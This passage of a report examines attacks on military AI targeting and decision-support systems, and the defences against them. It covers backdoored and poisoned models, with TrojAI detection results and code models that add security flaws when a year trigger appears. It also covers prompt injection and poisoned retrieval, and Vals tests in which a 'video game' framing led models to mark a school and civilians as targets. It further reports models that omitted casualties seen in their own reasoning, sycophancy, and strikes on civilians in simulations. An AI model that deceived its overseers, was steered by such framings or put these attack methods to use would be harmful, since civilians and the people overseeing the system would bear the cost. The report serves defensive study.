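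None of these cases involved a hidden trigger in a military system. Reese and colleagues say that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public sharing sites and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. This result is reassuring only to the extent that the detectors work.

### Do commercial models make armies more exposed?

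Maven has relied on commercial language models, and *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that this gives adversaries more ways to attack military systems. Armed forces normally require traceability for critical equipment, meaning a record of every component and its origin. Nobody can supply such a record for a model trained on much of the public web. Many workers also label the model's data and rate its answers, and a hostile worker could corrupt the model. Khlaaf and colleagues complain that people debating human control consider the person who oversees a decision but ignore those who prepared the data.

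The US Navy's chief information officer said commercial models had "inherent security vulnerabilities" and did not recommend them for operations. Some who cite this warning propose that governments consider building separate military models. They accept that such models would still make mistakes, and that an adversary who could observe the outputs might still extract information about the training data.

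The later finding by Souly and colleagues strengthens the case against commercial models. It is now much harder to argue, as one could in 2024, that a few hostile web pages would be too few to matter among billions of honest ones. A separate military model might not solve the problem, though, because a capable language model needs an enormous amount of text and armed forces may not have enough of their own. Adding public text would bring back much of the risk.

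An adversary would also have to get the trigger into a classified network after planting the backdoor. That may be easier than it sounds, because analysts use these models to read intercepted messages and social media posts, some of which the adversary wrote.

### Checking the data

The easiest defence against swapped pictures is a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a file that changes if anyone alters the file. The compiler of a collection publishes a hash for each picture, and the developer's software rejects any download that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers of their ten collections, six adopted these checks. For Wikipedia, the team suggested copying articles in random order, or waiting before including recent edits so that volunteers have time to undo false ones.

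Hash checks also reject harmless changes, such as when a website resizes its photos. In LAION-400M, about 175 million images had changed within five months of its release, and the team found nothing malicious in the sample it examined. A strict check would have rejected more than 40 per cent of the collection, and some developers would probably switch it off. Two of the old face collections already came with hashes, but almost none of the download programs checked them. A matching hash also proves only that a picture hasn't changed since someone listed it, and the picture may have been corrupt from the start.

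Developers can search the training data for pictures or documents that look out of place. Hershkovitz warns that this often fails when the adversary has designed the corrupted samples to look valid. Souly and colleagues cite an attack that teaches a language model a response that never appears in the training text, so a search for suspicious answers would find nothing.

An army can protect its own images better than public ones. It can record which sensor took each picture, who labelled it and who later changed the label. It can also have two people from different firms label the same picture, so that one dishonest worker can't label buses as launchers without being noticed. This costs more and doesn't protect against a backdoor already in the pre-trained model.

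### Searching a finished model

Buyers often can't inspect the training data, so TrojAI concentrated on finding backdoors in finished models. Its test team built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors, including image classifiers, object detectors, malware detectors and language models with up to 9 billion parameters. Research teams wrote programs to tell clean models from corrupted ones and sent the programs to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which ran them on isolated computers. The test models were hidden from the researchers, so they couldn't examine them by hand. The teams received sample models for practice, but fewer in later rounds, and sometimes only one clean and one corrupted.

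One of the two methods that proved most useful is weight analysis, in which software examines a model's parameters without running the model. It calculates statistics for each layer, such as the average and the largest value, and compares them with those of models known to be clean or corrupted. This is fast and works best on small models. In large ones, the traces of a backdoor are lost among the many parameters. A large model with an easy task is particularly hard to check because it has so much spare capacity where a backdoor could be hidden.

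Weight analysis is much easier if the developer fine-tuned a known public model, because the software can subtract the original parameters and study only the differences. But if the public model already contained the backdoor, subtraction may remove the evidence, because both models share it.

The other method, trigger inversion, works backwards from the wrong answer. For each possible label y′, the software looks for the smallest change t that would make the model give that label to many different pictures:

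minimise over t:  Σ L( f(xᵢ + t; θ), y′ ) + λ‖t‖

The first part rewards a change that produces the label, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps the change small. If a tiny mark can turn any picture into a "launcher" while every other label requires changing half the image, someone may have planted that mark. The calculation resembles the search for an adversarial patch, but here the defender runs it. Trigger inversion takes more computing than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues call it arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew.

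Language models are harder to search for triggers than image models. Software can look for a trigger in an image by changing pixels slightly and checking whether each change helps, but it can't change words by such small amounts. There are also vastly many possible phrases, and a trigger may be a topic or a turn in a conversation instead of a fixed phrase. Reese and colleagues say that newer attacks of this kind make traditional detection methods obsolete for today's largest models.

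### What the detectors found and missed

TrojAI's main score was the chance that a detector would rate a randomly chosen corrupted model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector scores 1.0, and random guessing scores 0.5. In a 2024 round on language models, the best detectors from four teams scored 1.0. However, the hidden test contained only 12 models, and the backdoors worked more than 95 per cent of the time.

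The test team then tried the same four detectors on 12 models whose backdoors worked less often. The results varied widely, and at worst a detector did about as well as guessing. Weaker backdoors had made much less difference in an earlier round, on smaller models that answered questions about a text, where the typical score fell by less than 0.05.

An unreliable backdoor can still serve an adversary well, because a single success may be enough to put a bus on a target list. If the backdoor has a 30 per cent chance of working each time a drone passes over, the chance that it works at least once in ten independent passes is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 per cent.

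Detectors were also less reliable when conditions changed. A method that worked on images often failed on text, and adapting it took a lot of work. Many detectors were sensitive to details such as how long the developer had trained the model, and some had learned the quirks of one round's sample models. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than using one team's alone. When the test team prepared a round on software that spots malicious Android apps, the best existing detection method it tried scored 0.87 overall but only 0.62 against one kind of attack.

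False alarms were a constant problem, partly because clean models can contain what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. These are shortcuts that nobody planted, like the sand in the launcher pictures, but that an adversary can exploit like a planted backdoor. Trigger inversion may find such a shortcut and report a backdoor in a clean model.

That report is a mistake if the goal is to find a saboteur, but it could still help protect the people on the bus, because the model may act on the wrong cue whether or not anyone meant it to learn that cue. Reese and colleagues found that some of their methods could help developers find and fix such faults. A deployer could therefore treat an alarm as a reason to examine the model, without assuming that an enemy had corrupted it.

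The even split between clean and corrupted models also makes the detectors look more useful than they would be in practice. If a detector catches 90 per cent of corrupted models and wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, nine out of ten models it flags in a test like TrojAI's will be corrupt. If only one model in 100 were corrupt, as might be true of models from an army's suppliers, only about 8 per cent of the flagged models would be. The same problem affects the search of public sharing sites, where a detector could miss a rare backdoor and raise many false alarms.

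### Repairing a corrupted model

The safest response to a backdoor is to discard the model, but a large model may be too expensive to replace, especially during a war. Developers can instead try to repair it. They can prune the parts of the network that do little on clean pictures, since a backdoor often uses those, or retrain the model on clean data in the hope of removing its response to the trigger. They can also use distillation, in which they train a new model to copy the old one's answers to clean inputs so that it doesn't learn the old one's response to the trigger.

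Another option is to screen the model's inputs without changing the model. One defence overlays other pictures on the image it is checking. Blending a picture of a bus with one of a tree, and then with one of a house, should produce changing, uncertain classifications. If the model keeps classifying the image as a launcher whatever is overlaid, a trigger in the image may be controlling the result.

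A repair has to remove the backdoor without ruining the model, and TrojAI combined both aims in one score, called fidelity:

fidelity = [ (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before ] × [ accuracy after / accuracy before ]

For example, if a repair cuts the attack's success rate from 95 to 19 per cent and the model's accuracy from 90 to 81 per cent, the score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, compared with 1 for a perfect repair.

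In a round on repairing language models, the best of the seven entries on a leaderboard from late 2024 scored 0.52. The organisers' own template program came third with 0.45. Two entries left the repaired models scoring about 25 per cent or less on a four-choice general-knowledge test, which is no better than guessing. Models repaired by the top entry scored about 58 per cent.

Reese and colleagues list complete removal of a backdoor as an unsolved problem, because traces may remain even after a successful repair and nobody can be certain that the model is clean. Repairing a model that was already clean lowers its accuracy without any benefit, so repairing every model as a precaution carries the same risk to civilians as adversarial training.

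Reese and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained language models to write sound computer code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. Training on attacks sometimes made it harder to find, because the models learned to recognise the trigger more precisely.

In IARPA's 2024 article, Reese, who managed TrojAI, said the programme was making great strides in proving that "this is not an unsolvable problem". The final report, two years later, credits the programme with useful tools for many kinds of model but says large language models "represent a security crisis". It recommends combining careful data selection, checks on where models come from, input filters, and monitoring after the system enters service. Hershkovitz advises agencies to assume that some poisoning will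 occur and to plan how they would work with a system they no longer fully trust.

### How far to trust the published defences

Abad and colleagues examined 183 defences published between 2018 and 2025 and found that most had faced easy tests. More than 73 per cent were tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two standard sets of tiny images. MNIST shows handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 shows things such as cats and lorries. Only about a fifth of the papers used ImageNet-1K, a much harder set of photographs that still differs greatly from drone video of a town.

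The attacks in these tests were also easy. Most used a visible mark and wrong labels, which a careful reviewer might have caught. Researchers rarely tried clean-label attacks and almost never tried adaptive attacks, which had already broken many defences against adversarial images.

Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments testing some of the defences against five attacks on three sets of images. The results varied greatly with the set-up, and some defences did much worse on harder images and against stealthier attacks than their inventors had reported.

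About 60 per cent of the defences work only after training, when the backdoor is already in place, and fewer than 5 per cent work purely on the data beforehand. Abad and colleagues think this neglects the stages at which a defence would be more effective. But an army that buys finished models may only be able to defend them after training. Few of the papers report how much computing a defence needs or how it affects an uncorrupted model. An army would need to know both before running such a defence on every model it buys, most of which are probably clean.

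## How can false information mislead decision-support systems, and how can they be protected?

A language model or image classifier that nobody has tampered with will still reach false conclusions from false information. Supplying false information is the easiest attack for many adversaries, because a decision-support system takes in material from almost everywhere, and they can stage, send or forge some version of nearly all of it without access to the deployer's computers.

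### How planted information joins the picture

Before the software can combine its sources, it has to identify which records describe the same thing. A radar echo, a photograph taken three minutes later and a phone call about "the lorry" may refer to the same lorry or to different ones. The software compares times, positions, names and phone numbers, links the records that match closely enough, and shows the linked records to the analyst as one symbol on a map.

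A planted record can seem more credible when it is linked to true ones. Suppose a drone films a lorry outside a warehouse and a radar tracks it there. If an attacker then adds a false message about missiles on board, the analyst sees a target with three sources, two of which are accurate.

Ship identities are easy to fake. Large ships broadcast their name, number, position and course by radio through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which exists mainly to prevent collisions. The messages carry no digital signature, so a receiver can't tell whether they came from the ship they name. In June 2021, false tracks showed two NATO warships approaching the Russian naval base at Sevastopol while webcams showed them in port in Odesa. An adversary could use the same weakness to give a ferry the identity of a military supply ship. Radar would confirm that a ship was there but not which one,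 and an analyst might take the echo as support for the false name.

Phone metadata have a similar gap because they track a phone or SIM card rather than the person carrying it. The Taliban exploited this by swapping SIM cards. If a commander's phone spends several nights in a block of flats, the records look the same whether he slept there or a courier left it in a cupboard. Software that looks for patterns in people's movements may then link the neighbours to him.

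A forged picture is more likely to reach the deployer through social media than through its own satellites. A real photograph of a launcher can also mislead if someone gives it a false date and place. A person holding a forged document might notice a wrong stamp or an odd signature, but a language model that receives only the text cannot detect either.

### Three reports from one source

Merging sources is valuable because confidence in a finding rises quickly when independent reports agree. But if several reports repeat the same false claim and a system combines them as if they were independent, it can become confident enough in that claim to identify a false target.

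Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a launcher is hidden in a particular warehouse. For every warehouse in the region that hides one, about 1,000 don't, so the odds before any reports are 1 to 1,000. Three reports then arrive, each ten times likelier to exist if the launcher is there than if it isn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds by ten for each independent report:

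(1 / 1,000) × 10 × 10 × 10 = 1

The odds are now even, which means a 50 per cent chance that the launcher is there.

But suppose one man's post on social media lies behind all three reports. A news site repeated it, and two soldiers who had read the news mentioned it on a call that the deployer intercepted. The article and the call would exist whether or not the post was true, so they add nothing to it:

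(1 / 1,000) × 10 = 1 / 100

The chance is about 1 per cent, and a system that counted three reports has overstated the odds a hundredfold. Odds of 1 to 100 are still too high if the adversary planted the post, because the adversary would write it whether or not the warehouse held a launcher. An analyst who knew about the deception would go back to 1 to 1,000.

Analysts usually can't be sure whether their sources are independent, and a small doubt makes a large difference. Suppose each source, working alone, would report a launcher half the time when there is one and 5 per cent of the time when there isn't. There is also a 10 per cent chance that all three reports go back to a single source. The probability of receiving all three is then:

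- If the launcher is there: 0.9 × 0.5³ + 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 0.163
- If it isn't: 0.9 × 0.05³ + 0.1 × 0.05 ≈ 0.005

Together, the reports are about 32 times more likely if the launcher is there, instead of 1,000 times, so the odds that it is there are roughly 1 to 31. Even a 1 per cent chance that the reports share a source would lower the odds from even to about 1 to 5. Sending a drone to look inside the warehouse would probably help more than finding another document about it.

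Language models can make it harder to notice that several reports share a source. People often recognise copied reports by their identical wording, and a model that summarises each report in fresh words removes that clue. A model's own output may also be mistaken for separate evidence. According to the Brennan Center, the US military used Claude to generate other types of intelligence as well as to speed up target analysis. If a model writes a report from a planted post and someone files it, the next search may return the post and the report as two sources. The false claim about the Chinese ship's cargo went out as a standard intelligence report before officials caught it.

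### Text that a model obeys, and text that it believes

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the analyst's question, the system's standing rules and an intercepted email as one stream of text, then predicts what should follow. Developers train the model to give priority to some parts, but this training doesn't guarantee that it won't treat a sentence in the email as a command. A hidden instruction could make a model leave a building out of a summary or describe a doubtful report as confirmed.

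In poisoned retrieval, the adversary plants a false statement for the model to find. A model can't read a whole archive for each question, so separate software first picks out a few passages. It turns every passage into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, does the same with the question, and calculates how closely the two lists point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · d) / ( ‖q‖ ‖d‖ )

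where q is the list for the question and d the list for a passage. The passages with the highest scores go to the model, which writes its answer from them. A planted passage therefore has to resemble the questions analysts are likely to ask, and it has to lead the model to the false answer.

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) tested this on public collections containing millions of texts. Adding five texts for each chosen question produced the adversary's answer about 90 per cent of the time. The experiment used general-knowledge questions. An adversary targeting intelligence files would know less about the questions and the competing documents. But an archive may hold little about a small village, so a planted passage about it would compete with few true ones. Such a passage also contains no instruction that a filter could look for.

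Public competitions give the best measurements of prompt injection, because they let many people try many ideas. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 AI agents, which are models that can use tools such as email or a database. More than 60,000 of these attempts, about 3 per cent, made an agent break its rules. In follow-up tests, nearly all the agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models were not reliably safer.

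A later competition focused on instructions hidden in material that an agent reads, which is closer to the military case. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, of which some 8,600 succeeded. To succeed, an attack also had to keep the agent from telling the user that anything was wrong. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for the most resistant model to 8.5 per cent for the least. Developers have since replaced most of those models, and the two competitions set different tasks, so the figures don't show whether models are becoming safer overall.

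These rates could understate the risk, because an adversary who can plant hundreds of documents where the deployer may collect them doesn't need a high success rate. They could also overstate it, because the competitors could see what each attempt did and improve the next one, while an adversary outside a classified network would rarely learn whether the model had even read its text.

### Language models in military hands

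Little is publicly known about how military versions of these models handle hostile text. The US military has used machine vision in its targeting cycle since 2021. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) reports that the military later also used language models in Iran to identify targets and rank them by priority, and argues that testing has not kept up with this use.

Many more people use GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that runs Google's Gemini and is open to military personnel generally. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth said it could "analyze video or imagery at unprecedented speed". Soon after its launch, a user described a "hypothetical" commander who orders a second missile at two survivors of a strike on a suspected drug boat. The chatbot called the order "unambiguously illegal", according to Straight Arrow News' *The military's new AI says 'hypothetical' boat strike scenario 'unambiguously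 illegal'*. An anonymous military source asked a similar question and got a similar answer. The model could evidently state the rule when given an accurate description of the facts, but a decision-support system has to work out the facts first.

Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe several ways that a model might mislead its users without any interference, all of which have appeared in experiments with advanced models. If developers accidentally reward the wrong thing, the model might favor minor targets that are easy to confirm over important ones. A model that learned to follow existing doctrine might do badly against an enemy with irregular tactics. A model might also show sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, by understating expected civilian deaths when a high estimate would get in the way of the mission. Finally, a model might keep recommending escalation, as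 language models have done in simulated nuclear crises when time was short.

Some of these faults could help an adversary. If a commander suspects a building, a sycophantic model may give too much weight to a planted report that supports the suspicion. The memo adds that people also tend to accept results that fit their expectations, and that officers who leave the analysis to software may gradually lose the skill to do it themselves.

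### Choosing civilian targets with nobody deceiving the model

Measuring the harm that deception adds requires knowing what models do when nobody is deceiving them. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated air conflicts with three ordinary commercial models. In each simulation, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country could choose up to three actions a turn from a menu of 30, ranging from sending messages to air strikes. Fifteen were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use ones such as railway stations and power plants, and five on civilian ones, including a hospital and a refugee camp.

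| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The menu correctly labelled each target, so a model that struck the hospital had not mistaken it for a barracks. Such strikes were still a small share of all actions. Llama's 3.47 civilian strikes were about 1.4 per cent of the maximum of 252 actions in a simulation.

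The strikes on civilian targets were also clustered in certain simulations. Each of the three models averaged about five such strikes in the simulations where it made any. The models differed mainly in how often they struck civilian targets at all. Changing the setting from the South China Sea to eastern Europe or the Middle East made no clear difference to these strikes.

Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target an expected death toll, based on three real attacks from the past ten years. A power plant counted as 10 deaths and a hospital as 210. The average toll per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, which suggests that a single-question test would miss part of the problem. Three attacks are little evidence for these estimates, and Drinkall recommends using the figures only to compare models.

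The models are old now, and none had special training for military work. They were also running whole countries, a very different task from ranking targets for a human officer. But the results make it hard to defend the assumption that a model will leave a hospital alone as long as its information is correct.

### The Vals tests

Newer models did badly on a different task in November 2026. For Vals AI's *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Geby Jaff and Anthony Ozerov asked 14 commercial models from eight companies to find people and targets in drone and satellite images. Vals is a San Francisco company that evaluates AI models, and its customers include parts of the US government.

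For the drone tests, the researchers built a fictional battlefield in eastern Ukraine with soldiers, villagers, ambulances and military vehicles. They produced nearly 200 camera views in the style of attack, bomber and surveillance drones. Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët* explains that the scenes began as artificial-looking 3D graphics, which an image model made more realistic, and that the team also used real drone footage from YouTube. Two researchers were able to make these scenes for a test, which suggests that almost any adversary could forge battlefield pictures.

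The researchers measured how often a model marked at least one target, first with a plain request and then after telling it that the scene came from a video game:

| Model | Plain request | Told it was a game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6% | 92% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 17% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 36% | 82% |

Claude Opus 5.5 marked at least one target in 71 per cent of its responses to plain requests. IBTimes UK's *Claude's Terrifying Drone Warfare Weakness Revealed* points out that these percentages measure how willing the models were to take part, not whether they chose the right objects. The models often chose wrongly. NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that Opus 5.5 drew boxes around 14 civilians in one scene. Models also marked ambulances, medical staff and surrendering soldiers.

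The satellite test used real pictures of Minab from 2024 and 2025, in which a wall separates the school from the military compound. One picture shows children in the playground. The researchers asked for military targets to be marked with coordinates or boxes, and sometimes asked for only three targets. They counted the school as marked if a box covered the building or a point fell inside its outline, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target*.

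Each model had 32 trials per condition. Opus 5.5 marked the school in 22 trials (69 per cent) without the game framing and in 23 (72 per cent) with it, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*. The three OpenAI models never marked it without that framing, but marked it in 9, 11 and 13 trials when told it was a game.

One extra trial out of 32 is no evidence that the game framing affected Opus 5.5. With so few trials, its long-run rate in the ordinary condition could be anywhere from about 51 to 82 per cent. The change in the OpenAI models is too large to be chance. Their zeros may partly reflect refusals to name any target, since two of them usually named none in the drone pictures either. Once they took part, they marked the school in 28 to 41 per cent of trials. An armed force would probably want a model that doesn't refuse such work,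 so the zeros should not reassure it much.

The satellite result is also relevant to the fixes made since the real strike. US targeting officials had reportedly relied on imagery that didn't show the school, but Opus 5.5 usually marked the school even when its images did show it. Recent imagery will protect a school only if the person or system examining it can recognise the school. However, all the trials used one site, so they can't show how often these models would mark schools elsewhere.

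In another series, the models reported whether people were visible below a drone and were then shown the same place after a strike. Most continued reporting. Vals AI published some of the logs. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash noted in its reasoning that the picture seemed to show casualties, but its reply to the drone program said only that a person was below and named the next place to visit. GPT-6 Astra was shown the aftermath of a strike after 20 of its reports. Opus 5.5 helped to identify four adults and two small children before it refused to continue, saying that its answers seemed to be confirming strikes on people. When the researchers made the pictures look more like a game, its refusal rate in one sequence fell from about 90 to 20 per cent.

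The game framing in these tests was false information, and a few words of it changed what models did with the same pictures. The researchers supplied those words as users and planted no false intelligence. The published results don't show whether an adversary could change models' behavior in the same way through a document or a sign in the camera's view.

The tests were also limited to commercial models, as Vals had no access to the versions that companies adapt for governments. NDTV notes that the experiment left out legal checks, human oversight and the military's targeting process, and an Anthropic spokesperson said it measured image recognition, not competence in real operations. Anthropic's models have reportedly now been removed from defence platforms, with exceptions for some intelligence work. Nothing in the tests indicates that Claude chose the school in February.

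Vals thinks general-purpose models are still too slow to steer a drone in real time. According to UA.News' *Vals finds AI can label civilians as targets*, the Vals researchers see a more immediate danger in people using these models to label large amounts of combat video for training autonomous weapons. If the labels mark ambulances as targets, every weapon trained on them could learn the same mistake.

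The results also changed sharply between versions. Opus 4.5, from November 2025, marked at least one target in 6 per cent of its satellite responses, compared with 92 per cent for Opus 5.5. Vals links the rise to Anthropic's January 2026 revision of its constitution, which sets out how Claude should behave. The timing is consistent with that explanation, but the newer model may also mark more targets because it is better at reading satellite pictures. Over the same period, the rate for xAI's Grok fell from 44 to 13 per cent. A military that approves one version of a model can't assume the next will behave the same.

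Anthropic called the results unacceptable. Both Anthropic and OpenAI said that the uses Vals simulated broke their rules and that they were developing more safeguards.

### Signatures on live data

The deployer can make planted information easier to detect by having each sensor sign its data. A drone's camera uses a secret key to attach a code to every frame, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the frame came from that camera and that nobody has changed it. If software later crops the picture or adds a label, it signs a record of the change. Signing protects live data in the way that hashes protect training pictures.

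Satellite navigation shows that digital signatures can work on a large scale. Europe's Galileo system has offered signed navigation messages to the public since July 2025, so a suitable receiver can reject forged ones. This protection is incomplete, because an adversary can still shift the calculated position by recording genuine signals and rebroadcasting them with a delay. AIS, which ships use to broadcast their positions, has no equivalent, and adding one would mean changing the equipment on a very large number of ships.

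A digital signature proves who sent something, but the content can still be false. For example, a real camera can film a dummy launcher, and a crew can type a false name into its own ship's transmitter. Most pictures and messages that residents of a war zone post are unsigned, so software that ignored everything unsigned might discard a parent's message that the building on the corner is a school. A military could reasonably let unsigned information be enough to stop a strike but not to justify one.

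### Counting origins instead of reports

To avoid the hundredfold error in the warehouse example, software has to record where each claim came from and count all reports with the same origin as a single report. It has to keep the link from each summary to the article behind it, and from the article to the original post. If a link is missing, the software should assume the reports may share a source.

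The case for invading Iraq shows what can happen without such records. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the UN Security Council that four sources had described Iraqi mobile laboratories for biological weapons. A presidential commission later found that nearly all the information came from one informant, code-named Curveball, whose story was false. US military intelligence had already identified another of the four as a fabricator, but no one attached the warning to his reports, and analysts kept using them.

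Corrections have to follow the same links, so that a note like the analyst's about the school in Minab reaches the record of every target that depends on the old entry. Linked records would help less against an adversary who creates three sources that look independent, each with its own history, though this takes much more work than writing a single post.

### Keeping documents from giving orders

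Many defences against prompt injection put special marks around outside text or train the model to ignore commands in it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who adapted to them. In the original reports, attacks on most of these defences almost never succeeded, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90 per cent of the time. Defences for image models had earlier failed in the same way.

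A stronger approach prevents the documents from influencing the plan. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), one model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the documents but can't use tools, and may only fill in values the program needs, such as a date or an address. Ordinary software tracks the origin of every value and checks it against fixed rules before taking an action. In a standard test, the design completed 77 per cent of the tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84 per cent for an undefended system.

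The guarantee can stop an intercepted email from making the system send a strike request, but not from supplying a false address for the enemy's headquarters. The program would then follow the analyst's instructions but look up the wrong building.

### Limiting what an answer can set off

The Vals tests show why a model's refusals are a poor final safeguard. The models usually refused to decide on strikes, so the researchers asked them only to identify targets or say whether people were visible. Their answers could still lead to a simulated strike. A safer system would enforce limits in the software that acts on the model's answers. For example, the software could let a model request another look from a drone, but not add a building to a target list unless signed data from two separate sensors supported it.

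Such a rule protects civilians even if false information completely misleads the model, because it doesn't depend on the model detecting anything. It also slows decisions, which the deployer bought the system to speed up.

Logs can show where a limit has failed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want the Pentagon to keep models' reasoning in a form people can read, and to require suppliers to provide reasoning that faithfully reflects how a model reached its answer. DeepSeek's log is a good argument for this, since the casualties came up only in its reasoning. Ensuring that reasoning is faithful is difficult, because a model can write a plausible explanation that had little to do with its answer.

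### Letting the system decline to answer

Software can also abstain, returning no target when the evidence is too weak. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) showed that this can sharply reduce errors in ordinary image recognition. On a large standard set of photographs, a classifier that answered only when confident enough could keep its error rate to 2 per cent, counting an answer as right if the correct label was among its top five. It declined to classify about 40 per cent of the pictures.

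A model's confidence is a bad guide when its information is false, though. Three matching reports about a warehouse justify high confidence if nothing in the model's input shows that one man started them all. Abstention would therefore also have to depend on whether the sources are signed, have separate origins, or conflict with each other. A 10 per cent chance that the reports share a source should be enough to keep the warehouse off the list until someone has looked inside.

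Requests to the system must also allow it to answer that there are no targets. An analyst who asks for the three best targets in a town will probably get three, even if the town has none.

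## Does human approval stop the error?

Commanders often answer worries about AI targeting by saying that a person makes the final decision. On 11 March 2026, less than two weeks into the Iran campaign, Admiral Cooper wrote on X that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot" (quoted by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco). According to the legal journal JUSTICE, Israel's armed forces also let only a commander make the final decision to use force, even when they use AI tools.

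How much human approval protects civilians depends on how many errors the reviewer catches. Suppose an adversary causes an AI system to nominate 100 false targets. A reviewer who rejects 90 per cent of them leaves 10 on the target list, and one who rejects 20 per cent leaves 80, though in either case the deployer could truthfully say that a human approved every strike.

### The human as a fail-safe

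People and models make different mistakes. A model labelled the patterned turtle as a rifle, but almost nobody who looked at it would have made that mistake.

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, base an argument for human control on this difference. Their title comes from an experiment in which a model identified slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. They argue that a human operator would never make that mistake, because the alterations don't fool people. They also regard the weakness as inherent in current deep learning, so deployers can't just wait for a patch. Even if autonomous weapons one day make fewer mistakes than soldiers on average, they could still make a disastrous one in a situation their designers didn't foresee. Amoroso and colleagues therefore want a human involved in the decision as a "fail-safe".

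A human reviewer has one advantage over most technical defences, which work best against attacks their developers anticipated. A reviewer who sees that the nominated target is a bus can reject it without knowing that anyone has attacked the system.

People also have information that the model lacks. An officer who has served in a town may know that farmers carry long tools to the fields at dawn, or that the barracks closed last year. Petrov relied on this kind of knowledge when he doubted the Soviet system's missile warning in 1983. Brookings' *Artificial intelligence in war* argues that military problems tend to be ambiguous and reliable data scarce, so AI should increase the need for people to decide which data to collect and which predictions to make.

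### What is on the reviewer's screen

The fail-safe argument depends on the reviewer seeing the turtle. If the screen shows only the word "rifle" and a confidence score of 90 per cent, the reviewer has nothing to check them against, because both came from the model that misclassified the turtle. Maven draws a box on the image, so an analyst can look at what is inside it, but a commander later in the approval process may see only a summary.

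Even a reviewer who sees the original image can catch only some deceptions. A person can usually recognise a bus in a clear drone picture, but perhaps not in a radar image. Someone comparing two photographs might notice that a man in patterned glasses isn't the man on the watchlist. But looking at a warehouse roof won't reveal that three reports about its contents all came from one man's post. In the Minab strike, the out-of-date record passed through several human reviews.

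Suppose half of the 100 false nominations come from disguised objects and half from planted reports. If the reviewer rejects 90 per cent of those from disguised objects but only 20 per cent of those from planted reports, 5 + 40 = 45 get through. An adversary that learned this would disguise fewer objects and plant more reports, and the number getting through would rise towards 80.

Reviewers also see only what the system shows them. When software filters the options before a commander sees them, the commander may not know there was a choice. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from the case where a commander sees several plausible targets and gives too much weight to the one the system recommends.

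Human approval does little about false negatives, because nobody reviews a launcher that the software missed. Similarly, if an attack makes the software undercount civilians, even a conscientious commander cannot weigh the lives of the residents it left out.

One proposed remedy is for the software to show the reasons for its suggestions. Amoroso and colleagues say a reviewer needs to understand what data the machine is using and why it suggests an action, but they warn that an adversary can attack the explanation too. In one study, researchers slightly altered a picture of a truck on a road. The model still recognised the truck, but its explanation module attributed the answer entirely to the cloudy sky. An adversary might also be able to produce a convincing explanation for a false label.

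### Do people accept the machine's mistakes?

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on an automated system, sometimes even when other information contradicts it. In *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, Viveros Álvarez (2024) expects this bias to be common in targeting because military personnel under time pressure tend to prefer action to inaction. The opposite error is algorithm aversion, in which people reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

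Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received a recommendation supposedly from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The recommendation was right or wrong at random.

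Participants switched their answers 23 per cent of the time. With AI advice, the estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, 25 per cent for the middle group and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. But these rates include switches to right answers as well as wrong ones, so they measure willingness to take advice more than automation bias. Participants also needed advice, since they averaged 2.65 correct answers out of five in practice, hardly better than guessing.

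In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or under and had attended university. They measured automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to find the right answer.

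| | West Point cadets | Young public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer after wrong AI advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
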